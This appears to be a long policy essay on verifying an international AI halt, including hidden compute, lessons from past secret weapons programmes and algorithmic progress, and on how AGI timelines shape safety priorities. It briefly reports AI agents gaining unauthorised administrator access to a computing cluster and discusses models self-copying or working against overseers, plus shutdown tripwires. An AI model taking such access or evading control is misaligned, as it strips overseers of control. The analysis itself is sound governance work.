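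A state could also avoid building a single large site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller clusters. A state could also hide chips in secret rooms inside declared data centres. Inspectors and security cameras might find such rooms, but satellites would not. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accordingly treats imagery as one method among several.

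*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a facility with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, but that nobody can completely rule out a hidden one. The smallest facility that rivals could reliably find depends on what intelligence agencies can do with all their methods combined, which they do not publish. The best public evidence on how long a state can keep such a secret comes from older weapons programmes.

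### What exposed earlier secret programmes

| Programme | People involved | How long it stayed secret | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, US | About 125,000 at its peak | Three years from the public, hardly at all from the Soviet Union | Soviet spies inside the project |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | Tens of thousands | About 17 years | A senior scientist who defected |
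| Iraq's nuclear weapons programme | Several thousand | About nine years | Inspections after a lost war |

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Only a few leaders in Congress knew what they were paying for. When a Senate committee under Harry Truman began asking about the project's enormous factories in 1943, the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. Meanwhile, several of the project's scientists were passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. The secrecy itself was also a clue to the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

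The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, which provided for no routine inspections, and then greatly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. The West learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

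Iraq began secretly enriching uranium after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. International inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. American satellites photographed the main enrichment plant, but analysts did not recognise it, partly because Iraq was using a method from the 1940s that they considered obsolete. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors gained much wider access and found the equipment with help from a defector.

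In all three cases, a large workforce and large buildings were not enough to expose the programme. Outsiders saw important signs but misunderstood them until an insider or an inspector explained them. A hidden AI project would be just as hard to recognise, because a data centre looks much like any other warehouse with a good power supply. These cases may make secrecy look harder than it is, since nobody can study a programme that was never discovered.

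Rivals do have some advantages they lacked in the 1980s. AI programmes keep their most important secrets on computers, which AI is making easier to break into. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also expects intelligence agencies to look for front companies and factories that could become data centres. But a state with better AI can use it to improve its own security, and may need fewer people who could defect.

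### Races against rivals who were not racing

Governments have also believed in secret projects that did not exist. Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists urged the United States to study atomic weapons because they feared that Germany would build them first. Germany decided against a full-scale effort in June 1942, before most of the Manhattan Project's work had begun. By late 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany had no bomb, but the American project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left it on moral grounds.

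In the late 1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range nuclear missiles by about 1961. This "missile gap" helped to justify a rapid American build-up. A new estimate in 1961 found that the Soviets had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew partly out of a similar mistake. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were also cheating on the treaty banning these weapons, but the United States had abandoned its programme.

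These mistakes matter for AI because a country that suspects a rival of hiding a programme may start one of its own. A government that overestimates a rival's secret progress could also rush past its own safety checks for no reason. Governments can also underestimate a rival. Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build an atomic bomb than it did, and its first test in 1949 surprised them. Inspections would therefore be useful even if nobody was cheating, provided they were thorough enough that governments could believe them when they found nothing.

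### How a halt weakens over time

Suppose governments agree to stop large training runs and everyone complies at first. The amount of computing power needed to build dangerous AI would still fall if algorithms kept improving. If the requirement today is *C*, and algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, the requirement after *t* years is

*C* / *g*^*t*.

Nobody knows how many operations it takes to train dangerous AI, so the 5 × 10²⁶ operations of the large run described above can serve as a stand-in. The table also gives the result as the number of H100s that would complete the training in a year.

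| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Operations needed after 10 years | H100s needed after 10 years | H100s needed after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1.1-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 15,000 | 5,900 |
| 1.5-fold | 8.7 × 10²⁴ | 690 | 12 |
| Threefold | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 1 | 1 |

A threefold yearly improvement is close to the rate Epoch AI measured for language models. After a ten-year halt at that rate, a single chip from 2022 could train the dangerous model in eight months. At 1.5-fold a year, a secret group would need about a megawatt of power and several hundred chips, which would fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

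The threefold rate can't continue for long. After 20 years it would allow one chip to train the model in six minutes, and it's hard to believe any method could do that. A halt should also slow progress well before then. If the biggest advances in algorithms depend on large increases in computing power, as one study of past advances found, researchers limited to small experiments would have trouble discovering or testing them. Investors would have less reason to pay for the research, and many of the best researchers would move to other fields. An agreement could also ban some of the research outright.

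However, progress probably would not stop. Companies would still want to make permitted AI cheaper to run, and some of those improvements would help a secret project. Researchers could also use AI built before the halt. Models that can solve open mathematical problems might help a small group find better algorithms with hardly any outside contact. The yearly rate during a halt might therefore be anywhere from just over 1 to 2 or more, and the table shows how much the rate affects the results.

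Cheaper chips would add to the problem. Davidson forecasts that computing will get about 1.33 times cheaper each year. If algorithms also improve 1.5-fold each year, training would be about a thousand times cheaper after ten years, so a run that costs $500 million today would cost about $500,000. An agreement could slow this by restricting chip factories, but those factories also make chips for phones, cars and games, so the restrictions would affect far more than AI.

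A group might also succeed through a lucky breakthrough. One contributor to the older forum discussion *Will AGI surprise the world?* feared that AGI could appear "out of nowhere", because a single breakthrough has occasionally made a computation 20 orders of magnitude faster. Another replied that such leaps usually happen when someone first takes a problem seriously, and that people have already found the large speedups by the time a problem is worth a lot of money. AI companies have spent heavily on efficiency for years, so a leap of that size seems unlikely, but a smaller one could still help a group that is close to succeeding.

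A secret project would need chips to run its AI as well as to train it. A group with a dozen chips could run only a few copies, whereas a project to reach superintelligence through automated research might need many thousands. A few copies might be enough for misuse, such as an attack on a power grid. A small group that broke a halt would therefore be more likely to produce a dangerous tool than to overtake the rest of the world, unless its algorithms also needed very little computing power to run. But if everyone else had obeyed the halt, they might have no equally capable AI to defend themselves with.

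Such a group would be very hard to find. If each member had a 1% chance per year of giving the secret away, a project of 1,000 people would almost certainly be exposed within a year, while a group of ten would have a 90% chance of staying secret that long. The group's electricity bill would attract no attention, so investigators would have to rely on purchase records, informants and the group's own mistakes.

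### Forcing companies to disclose what they have

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make AI more dangerous by encouraging rivals to race. He changed his mind because he came to believe they would race as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to learn of a secret American AGI project through espionage, as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project, so secrecy would mainly keep the American public and outside scientists uninformed.

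He proposes that company leaders publicly promise not to train AGI in secret, and that companies and governments adopt rules that would expose anyone who broke the promise:

- Once its models pass agreed scores, a company publishes its best internal results on all the abilities of interest.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get closely monitored access to the models that the company uses internally.
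- The company publishes and updates a safety case, its explanation of why it believes it is not endangering the public, and lets employees criticise it freely.

Kokotajlo estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking whether the AI is safe. Anthropic's private estimate of its acceleration was higher than its public one, which supports his view that voluntary disclosure is not enough.

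Giving 10,000 people access to a dangerous model is also risky, because one dishonest researcher or stolen password could let a criminal use it before anyone had prepared. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks companies and officials exaggerate this danger. His argument is strongest for sharing test results and safety cases, because the public can learn a lot from them and they are of little use to an attacker. We think access to the most dangerous models should be limited to a much smaller group, at least at first.

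### AI 2040's agreement between the United States and China

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan that also covers hidden state programmes. In its scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend this course, which they call Plan A, but do not predict that governments will follow it.

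Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the agreement works. The two countries do not trust each other, so each must be able to check the other's compliance:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres.
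3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where inspectors from the other side install monitoring equipment. The equipment would take one or two years to develop.
4. From the early 2030s, they raise a shared limit on AI's abilities together, and in the middle of the decade they pause at the level of the best human experts.
5. They use that AI to work on alignment, and allow superintelligence only when they are satisfied that it is safe.

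The authors expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten reports their estimate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (rapid improvement driven by AI's own research) and a decisive advantage over everyone else. That estimate is one reason the plan has a deadline. Arms-control agreements also tend to collapse eventually, and once the kind of hardware a university owns can train dangerous AI, neither side can verify that the other is complying.

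A reader's discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. The summary's figure of 1.5% is slightly above this range, so it is a fairly cautious assumption. The estimate covers only the diversion of the chips, not the chance that someone discovers the project later.

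A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100s could still carry out the 5 × 10²⁶ operations of our stand-in in about ten days. The "more than a decade" is the time needed to overtake rivals with roughly a hundred times as much computing power, not the time needed to train a model of that size. If a model of that size is enough to do serious harm, the agreement would be far less effective at preventing a state from secretly building a weapon than at preventing it from secretly overtaking its rivals.

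AI Futures Project gives a secret project in this scenario less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough, according to a passage quoted by one of its readers. Even modest surveillance threatens a project that has to last ten years. If the chance of discovery is 20% a year, 11% of such projects stay hidden for the decade. If it is 5%, which seems closer to the Soviet and Iraqi experience, 60% do. The estimate of less than 10% therefore depends either on much better detection than in those cases or on the secret project being too slow. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its team members disagreed about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

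The same reader objects that China would not need to win. It is behind, so it might gain by signing the agreement to slow the Americans down while carrying on in secret. This worry is reasonable, but cheating would risk collapsing the agreement, which would put China back in a race it was losing.

The plan requires companies to make their research public, so a secret project could use what they publish. To limit this, it suppresses improvements in algorithms and relies on more chips for progress, because a secret project can copy published ideas but not chips. Tom Davidson criticises that choice for leaving "dry tinder", a vast number of chips that participants could immediately turn to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. Restricting chips and tolerating some progress in algorithms would avoid this, and one commenter thought it might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. But a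 secret project would then benefit from the improving algorithms.

The agreement would also work best if it began early. One of the plan's defenders in that discussion thinks the outlook is good if the agreement starts a year before the automated coder arrives, and much worse if AI is already speeding up research. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, the time for that early start may have passed or be very near.

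### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, wants a longer halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one that could last for decades, led by the United States and China but binding on every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

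Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict. About 1,000 H100s could reach it in a month, and training some models already available to download took four or five times as many operations. People could keep using existing models. Governments would trace chips, inspect data centres, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They would sanction a country that refused to comply and, as a last resort, disrupt its project.

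Low limits give the agreement more time before better algorithms undermine it, but perhaps not enough. We use 5 × 10²⁶ operations as a stand-in for what dangerous training takes today. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that requirement would fall below the upper limit in about 6 years and below the lower one in about 10. If they improved 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 15 and 27 years. The negotiators could lower the limits, but a single H100 can already perform 10²² operations in under ten months, so going much lower would mean monitoring individual computers.

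The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that later advances could weaken it. The ban on research is both the most necessary part of a long halt and the hardest to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but a researcher could keep an idea about algorithms private until the hardware to test it costs less than a car.

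### The price of verification

Enforcing an agreement strict enough to stop a small group would require monitoring a great many innocent people. One reader of the AI Futures Project objects that Plan A would let the American and Chinese governments monitor all computing in real time, which he finds "as or more scary" than superintelligence. This exaggerates the monitoring needed at first, when dangerous training takes thousands of specialised chips in a few large buildings, but it becomes more accurate as the number of chips needed falls. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule and could expose sensitive information, though they think the present race is worse.

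Kokotajlo wants researchers to publish their work so that a company cannot secretly build AGI and outsiders can check whether it is safe. One critic of AI Futures Project's plan wants criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods, because he expects someone will eventually publish an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replies that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

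Another reader points out that if American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories to enforce restrictions, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could then use it without the other's knowledge. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from criminals, but the two states best able to exploit it would already have it.

Publishing what AI can do, while restricting the few methods that would greatly reduce the computing power it needs, seems better than complete openness or complete secrecy. This would be hard to administer, because someone would have to recognise a dangerous method before it was published, and the people best able to do so often work for the companies that want to use it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes more public knowledge of how companies train AI, but objects that Plan A gives no procedure for deciding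 what to allow, though it explains in detail how the two countries would see each other's computing.

Politics may prevent any of this. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman observes that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts can block a president who tries to take over either. Other governments would have similar difficulties. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is more optimistic about rules for large-scale AI than about detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. He argues that research on verification now can reduce the costs and security concerns that would otherwise make governments refuse. Having working monitoring equipment ready would remove one reason to refuse, even if no one proposes an agreement until after another crisis.

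## How the expected date changes which work to do first

Monitoring equipment takes years to develop, so work on it has to start before anyone knows whether governments will want it. People who worry about dangerous AI have long disagreed about when such early work is worthwhile. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, was trying to decide whether the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was doing anything useful. He discussed it by phone with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript and the emails they exchanged over the next six weeks.

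### A bomb that nobody understands

Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even if the timing is poor. He also compared safety research to defusing a bomb. For example, he wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved unexpectedly.

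Karnofsky compared early work on AI safety to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought that even if AI would become dangerous, people who knew nothing about what it would look like were unlikely to produce anything useful to those who later had to make it safe, and they would do better to work on other important problems. Amodei thought that there might be no such danger, or that it might be quite different from what people imagined. The steps that seemed to prevent it might be the ones most likely to cause it.

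The disagreement had little to do with the date. Tallinn gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, and Karnofsky found that reasonable. But Karnofsky expected narrower AI tools to come first and make the institute's work obsolete. For instance, an AI that could only do philosophy might quickly redo all the institute's work and go much further.

Karnofsky also expected the first AGI to work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to a person. Tallinn replied that a short additional program could turn such an adviser into a system that acts. Karnofsky seemed to be relying on the first AGI only giving advice, having no harmful side effects, and never helping anyone build a more dangerous kind. Tallinn put the chance of all three at less than 10%.

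Fifteen years later, Amodei's doubts look well founded. He had suggested that a company such as Google might change everyone's ideas about intelligent systems, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Tallinn was right that people would turn advisers into agents. Karnofsky was right that AI tools would speed up research, but some of the most capable tools are themselves dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. His argument for waiting works only if people have time to use the tools before the danger arrives.

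### Which work gains from waiting

In 2014 Toby Ord examined the question more generally in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. A researcher might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then find that it was wrong, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that new tools had made the work easy. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

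Other work loses value if people put it off. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course early. Someone who learns a skill at the start of a career can use it for longer. Recruitment can compound, and Ord thought an early hour spent on it could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has stages that must be done one after another, though he was least sure how much this reason mattered.

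One reader objected that a movement needs research to gather around, and that trying things teaches people what they can't learn from theory. Ord had already granted much of this. He supported some early research, but mainly because it could attract more researchers and show which risks were credible.

Ord's advice depended on surveys that put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. With 25 to 35 years to prepare, he recommended a decade of mostly building capacity and choosing a direction, followed by more direct research. That decade ended in 2024, so by that schedule even someone who still expects AGI in the 2040s should now favour more direct work.

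Suppose a quick project takes 2 years and is worth 1, while a slow one takes 10 years and is worth 3. Each counts only if it is finished before dangerous AI arrives, so its expected value is its worth multiplied by the chance of finishing in time.

| Chance of having 2 years | Chance of having 10 years | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 15% | 0.6 | 0.45 |
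| 72% | 24% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The slow project wins when the chance of having ten years is more than a third of the chance of having two. The first row roughly matches Ord's own forecast for transformative AI. The third comes from the forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that Ord reproduces in *Broad Timelines*, his essay for Forethought, which gives the probability that AI will match top experts during each American presidential term. Kokotajlo was one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, yet his forecast put the two projects exactly level. (His group has since moved its dates forward.)

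With a constant annual hazard, the slow project scores higher whenever the median is more than about five years away. If the hazard falls over time, the slow project can score higher even with a very early median. Suppose someone gives only a 30% chance of having two years, but thinks that if AI gets past that point without becoming dangerous, some obstacle will probably hold it back for a long time. If they give a 15% chance of having ten years, the slow project scores 0.45 and the quick one 0.3.

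The example assumes that both projects take the same total amount of work. This can be realistic for a book or a proposed treaty, where much of the time is spent waiting for other people to respond. But if the slow project occupies a team full-time for ten years, it should be compared with five quick projects done in a row. If the chance of having enough time falls evenly from 90% at two years to 50% at ten, those five projects together score 3.5, and the slow project would have to be worth more than 7 to beat them.

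### Acting as if time is short

The main argument for concentrating on early arrival is that the world would be least prepared for it. Governments would have had little time to pass laws, companies would still have weak security, and few people would know how to help. People who are now at school can work on the problem if dangerous AI arrives in 2045, but almost all the work has to come from people already in the field if it arrives in 2028.

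Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a model. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the amount of work it needs could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Doubling the total work then adds about the same chance of success each time, so one more year of work adds a chance proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work the problem will ever receive. The value of work on early arrival relative to work on late arrival is

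(*p*ₑ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₑ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₑ),

where e stands for early and l for late, *p* is the probability of each, and *n* is how relevant today's work is likely to prove.

He defined early arrival as within 20 years and late arrival as the 50 years after that. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave him estimates of three factors, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The 0.22 is low because they thought early arrival much less likely, and the 10 is high because they expected the late problem to receive ten times as much work. Multiplying the medians gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on late arrival.

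That version assumes that today's work doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that effort attracts more effort and keeps growing exponentially. Under that assumption, work on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two results, and concluded that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other.

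The estimates varied too much to support anything more precise. Using everyone's lowest figures in the first version gives a ratio of about 0.1, and using everyone's highest gives about 150. But the probability of early arrival has clearly risen since 2015. If early and late arrival are now equally likely and the other medians stay the same, the ratio is 15 to 1 in favour of early work in the first version and 3 to 1 in the second. Those other medians have probably changed too, though, because many more people now work on early arrival, which lowers the value of adding another person.

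Burnout is one objection to treating every year as possibly the last. Suppose someone works 30% harder than usual and has to quit after three years. They will have done 3.9 years' worth of ordinary work, which a colleague at a normal pace will match before the end of the fourth year. Working that hard makes sense only if the danger arrives within about four years, and even then tired people may make worse decisions when mistakes do the most harm.

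Lost credibility could do more lasting damage. Cotton-Barratt points out that if AI has a 1% chance of arriving early, 99% of the time people will look back and think the chance was zero. Ord expects a similar reaction in 2027, because many journalists reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. He also worries that people who expect AI soon will compromise their principles to please today's powerful politicians and companies, and he prefers approaches that would still work if others replaced them. Stating a probability alongside a date helps a little, but many people will remember only the date.

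A third objection is that work that takes years to have an effect gets neglected. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, lists such work, including founding research fields, training students, doing foundational research and rising through a government department. His example is a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book would keep 80% of the value it would have if time were unlimited. When someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that it comes too late.

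Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. There turned out to be time, and many people have told him the book led them to work on these problems. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, the field of AI governance that Dafoe was trying to found barely existed, and it now employs hundreds of people. These successes show that slow work can have large effects. They are weaker evidence that there is still time for more of it, because they only required that AGI not arrive before 2026.

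### Plans for 2027 and for an unknown date

Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, planned for early arrival. His median forecast was that AI able to replace a top researcher at an AI company would arrive by 2027. He assumed that a company believed this and had promised to follow his plan if it caused no more than a three-month delay. He also assumed no scientific breakthroughs in safety and no major new laws or treaties.

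His plan has two minimum goals:

- By the time AI can replace a top researcher, companies must be able to stop anyone from stealing their models, and stop the models from copying themselves elsewhere.
- The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully working against the people using it.

Most of the plan is about achieving these goals through better security, tests and oversight. Companies would then use the AI to do, in under a year, safety research that might otherwise take humans a century. Hobbhahn gives fundamental research lower priority because relying on it to succeed in time would be too risky. He compares his plan to adding brakes to a car without considering seat belts or airbags.

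The plan relies on the kind of tool Karnofsky predicted in 2011, but without his assumption that it would be safe. The plan works only if people can trust the AI's research, because they would have little time to check a century's worth of it. Hobbhahn's date has held up well so far, because the AI Futures Project now also expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. His first goal still looks distant, since in July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters before anyone stopped them.

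Even an emergency plan includes some slow work. Hobbhahn notes that some of the security a company will need when it automates its research may take a few years to develop, and may not seem urgent before the automation happens. If research automation arrives in 2027, a company that hasn't started this work is already late.

The first commenter pointed out that the plan leaves everything to the companies. A plan involving governments would include demonstrating dangerous abilities to officials, preparing for emergencies, and deciding what other companies should do if one gets far ahead. Hobbhahn assumed that governments would not act in time, which was reasonable as a worst case. But if everyone plans this way, nobody will have proposals ready for officials after a serious incident.

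Ord's advice covers a much wider range of dates. He says uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick the date they like best, just as a mayor told that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't act as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for certainty, which will probably come too late for anything but crude emergency measures. He wants governments to prepare much more for early arrival. He suspects people already working on AI safety may have gone too far in that direction, though he admits he doesn't know exactly what they are all working on.

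Hobbhahn's and Ord's advice conflicts less than their dates suggest. Hobbhahn describes what an AI company should do if it expects to automate research within two years, while Ord describes how a whole community should spread its efforts. In Wiblin (2026), Ord accepts that different people should specialise in different dates, but thinks it would be a mistake for everyone to bet on the same one. Hobbhahn's plan could therefore be part of the mix Ord recommends.

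Sarma and colleagues address governments, which can't specialise in one date in the same way. Their paper compares the consequences of preparing too little with those of preparing too much. The harm could be severe if dangerous AI arrives before governments have prepared. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, early preparation will have cost money, but governments will still have gained experts and ways to test AI.

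The harms of preparing too much are less obvious. Badly designed rules may favour large companies over new ones, hold back the use of AI for defence, and discourage valuable research. These losses are easy to underestimate because nobody can count inventions that never happened. And because a catastrophe would be so bad, the possibility of one can seem to justify almost any precaution.

Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend starting with investments that are useful whatever the date, such as technical expertise in government, independent testing and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on certain dates, and officials should say which date they are assuming. The right moment to act also depends on the subject:

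- Security measures should respond to what AI demonstrably can do, even before its release, and should assume the earlier of the plausible dates.
- Support for research and infrastructure should continue at a steady pace, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.
- Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but governments need to build the systems for delivering it in advance.

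They say people should reconsider a late date if, for example, AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or does more than half of AI research. Both may happen soon. At METR's latest doubling time, AI's time horizon would grow from about a working week to two weeks around the turn of the year. By Anthropic's own count, Claude already led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August, although leading a task is not quite the same as automating it.

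Sarma and colleagues also doubt that such signs will automatically lead to a response. AI has already passed professional exams and many other supposed thresholds without much change in policy. They prefer to use the signs as part of a continuing assessment, which is more flexible but makes it easier for officials to dismiss each one. For the most serious dangers, it would be better to agree beforehand that a particular result requires a decision within a fixed time, without specifying what the decision should be.

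The framework's greatest weakness is the time it takes. Its authors accept that if the earliest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready. "Useful whatever the date" therefore means useful on any date after the first few years. To prepare for an early date, governments would need to begin with whatever they can finish soonest, such as arranging for outside experts to test unreleased models.

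### A long programme and a danger that stays hidden

A safety programme planned over 20 or 30 years usually assumes that people will see the danger coming. Ord's 2014 schedule relied on this, because researchers would build general capacity first and turn to specific problems once they could see them more clearly. But if a secret project built dangerous AI decades from now, perhaps during a halt that everyone else was obeying, outsiders might see nothing unusual until it was too late.

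The programme can still sensibly postpone some work, such as studying the weaknesses of a design that nobody has invented yet. But researchers can't wait for signs of a secret project before building the means to detect one, so monitoring belongs at the start of a long programme, even if the project it is meant to catch may not begin for 25 years.

Some of the delay comes from working out what each side will accept as proof. In Wiblin, Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their bomber fleets. Someone eventually suggested sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where the other side could see them. Ord argues that people find such solutions after thinking about a problem for years, while many who call an AI agreement impossible to verify have thought about it for less than a day. He suggests that the United States and China could similarly destroy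 equal numbers of chips.

The example is encouraging, but disarmament is easier to verify for bombers than for algorithms. Satellite images can show whether anyone has rejoined the halves of an aircraft left on a runway. Destroying chips would reduce what a state could do now, but the state could still secretly build more or learn to get the same results with fewer.

Starting late would also make monitoring less accurate. Investigators can already trace most AI chips to their owners, but a register that begins in ten years would have to reconstruct a decade of sales, including sales by companies that no longer exist. A chip is much easier to monitor from the day it leaves the factory than to find after it has changed owners several times.

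After that, someone has to keep the system running. If a monitoring agency has a 3% chance each year of losing its funding or its access, it has a 40% chance of lasting 30 years. Reducing the annual risk to 1% raises that chance to 74%. The agency's success would make its budget harder to defend, because governments tend to cut spending on threats that never seem to appear.

A long halt might become easier to maintain as people got used to it. Ord thinks it could discourage investment in more advanced AI. But he also sees a risk that unused chips would pile up and many countries would stop just short of the limit, ready to race if the halt ended. If that became a problem, governments could restrict the few companies that make essential equipment for chip factories.

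Ord also hopes that moral norms will make people unwilling to build such AI. He observes that intellectuals a century ago expected society to use genetic engineering to improve people as soon as it could, but by the time it could, almost everyone thought doing so was wrong. In 2018, however, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had secretly edited the genes of two babies. A strong norm had greatly reduced the number of people willing to do this, but not to zero. A norm against dangerous AI would make a project of a thousand people much harder to staff, but would help less against a group of ten.

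Safety research has a similar limitation, because it helps only if the people building AI use it, and a secret group might be careless or want to cause harm. Improving defences, for example by replacing weak encryption, does not require the builders' cooperation. A long programme that takes secret projects seriously should therefore put more into defence and monitoring than one that expects responsible companies to build the first dangerous AI.

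### Where the two kinds of danger compete

Some work would be valuable on nearly any date, as this comparison suggests.

| Work | If danger arrives by about 2028 | If it arrives decades later, perhaps in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI models from theft | Keeps them from criminals and hostile states | Denies a secret project a head start |
| Outside testing of unreleased models | Shows governments what companies have | Develops tests and trains future inspectors |
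| Tracing and monitoring chips | Could help to enforce an emergency pause | Gives inspectors a reliable starting point |
| Emergency plans for a particular company | Could be decisive | Probably out of date |
| Training students and founding research fields | Mostly too late | Supplies many of the people needed |
| Foundational safety research | Useful mainly if AI can finish it quickly | Has time to succeed |

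The first three rows deserve priority because they don't require anyone to settle the argument about timelines. But all three need people who understand security as well as AI hardware or software, so they compete for staff with each other and with AI companies.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers how to divide people and money between scenarios in which AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, skilled people are scarcer than money, because donors could not usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before then. Researchers and policy experts who can start immediately should therefore probably focus on early dates, while donors should focus on dates closer to 2035.

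Its argument also depends on how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. One researcher estimated that this future would be about 30% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, and another estimated 50%, mostly because a rapid early transition would be more likely to leave a handful of people in control. If they are right, and leaving aside which date is more likely, concentrating on 2027 makes sense only for someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. The researchers call their figures rough guesses and say they might have reached a different ranking on another day. The division of labour between workers and donors is more convincing, because it depends mainly on how long it takes to hire and train people.

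Donors with much of their wealth in AI companies' shares face a further problem. Forethought notes that a long delay could include a slump in which those shares crash. Donors would then lose money in the same scenario that gives long-term projects time to succeed. Those who want to prepare for 2035 or later should therefore move some of their shares into other investments now, even though they might miss further gains.

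The conflict over people is hardest to avoid in training, because the best teachers are often the researchers whose own work is most urgent. But training can make up for the lost research fairly quickly. If a researcher spends a year teaching two newcomers, and each is as productive as the researcher two years after starting, they make up the lost year two and a half years after they start. If they are only half as productive, it takes three years. Teaching is therefore a good choice for most expected dates after 2028, but not for someone who is confident that the danger will arrive by then.

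Monitoring for late secret projects needs a permanent staff with its own budget. Otherwise, whenever a new model causes alarm, governments will be tempted to move their few experts from counting chips to the emergency. Each move may be sensible, but if they leave several long gaps in the chip register, it could miss the chips that a secret project later uses. A small permanent staff would cost little compared with AI companies' spending, and would leave most experts free to work on the dangers that may arrive first.

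## Present harms, later dangers and the policies that serve both

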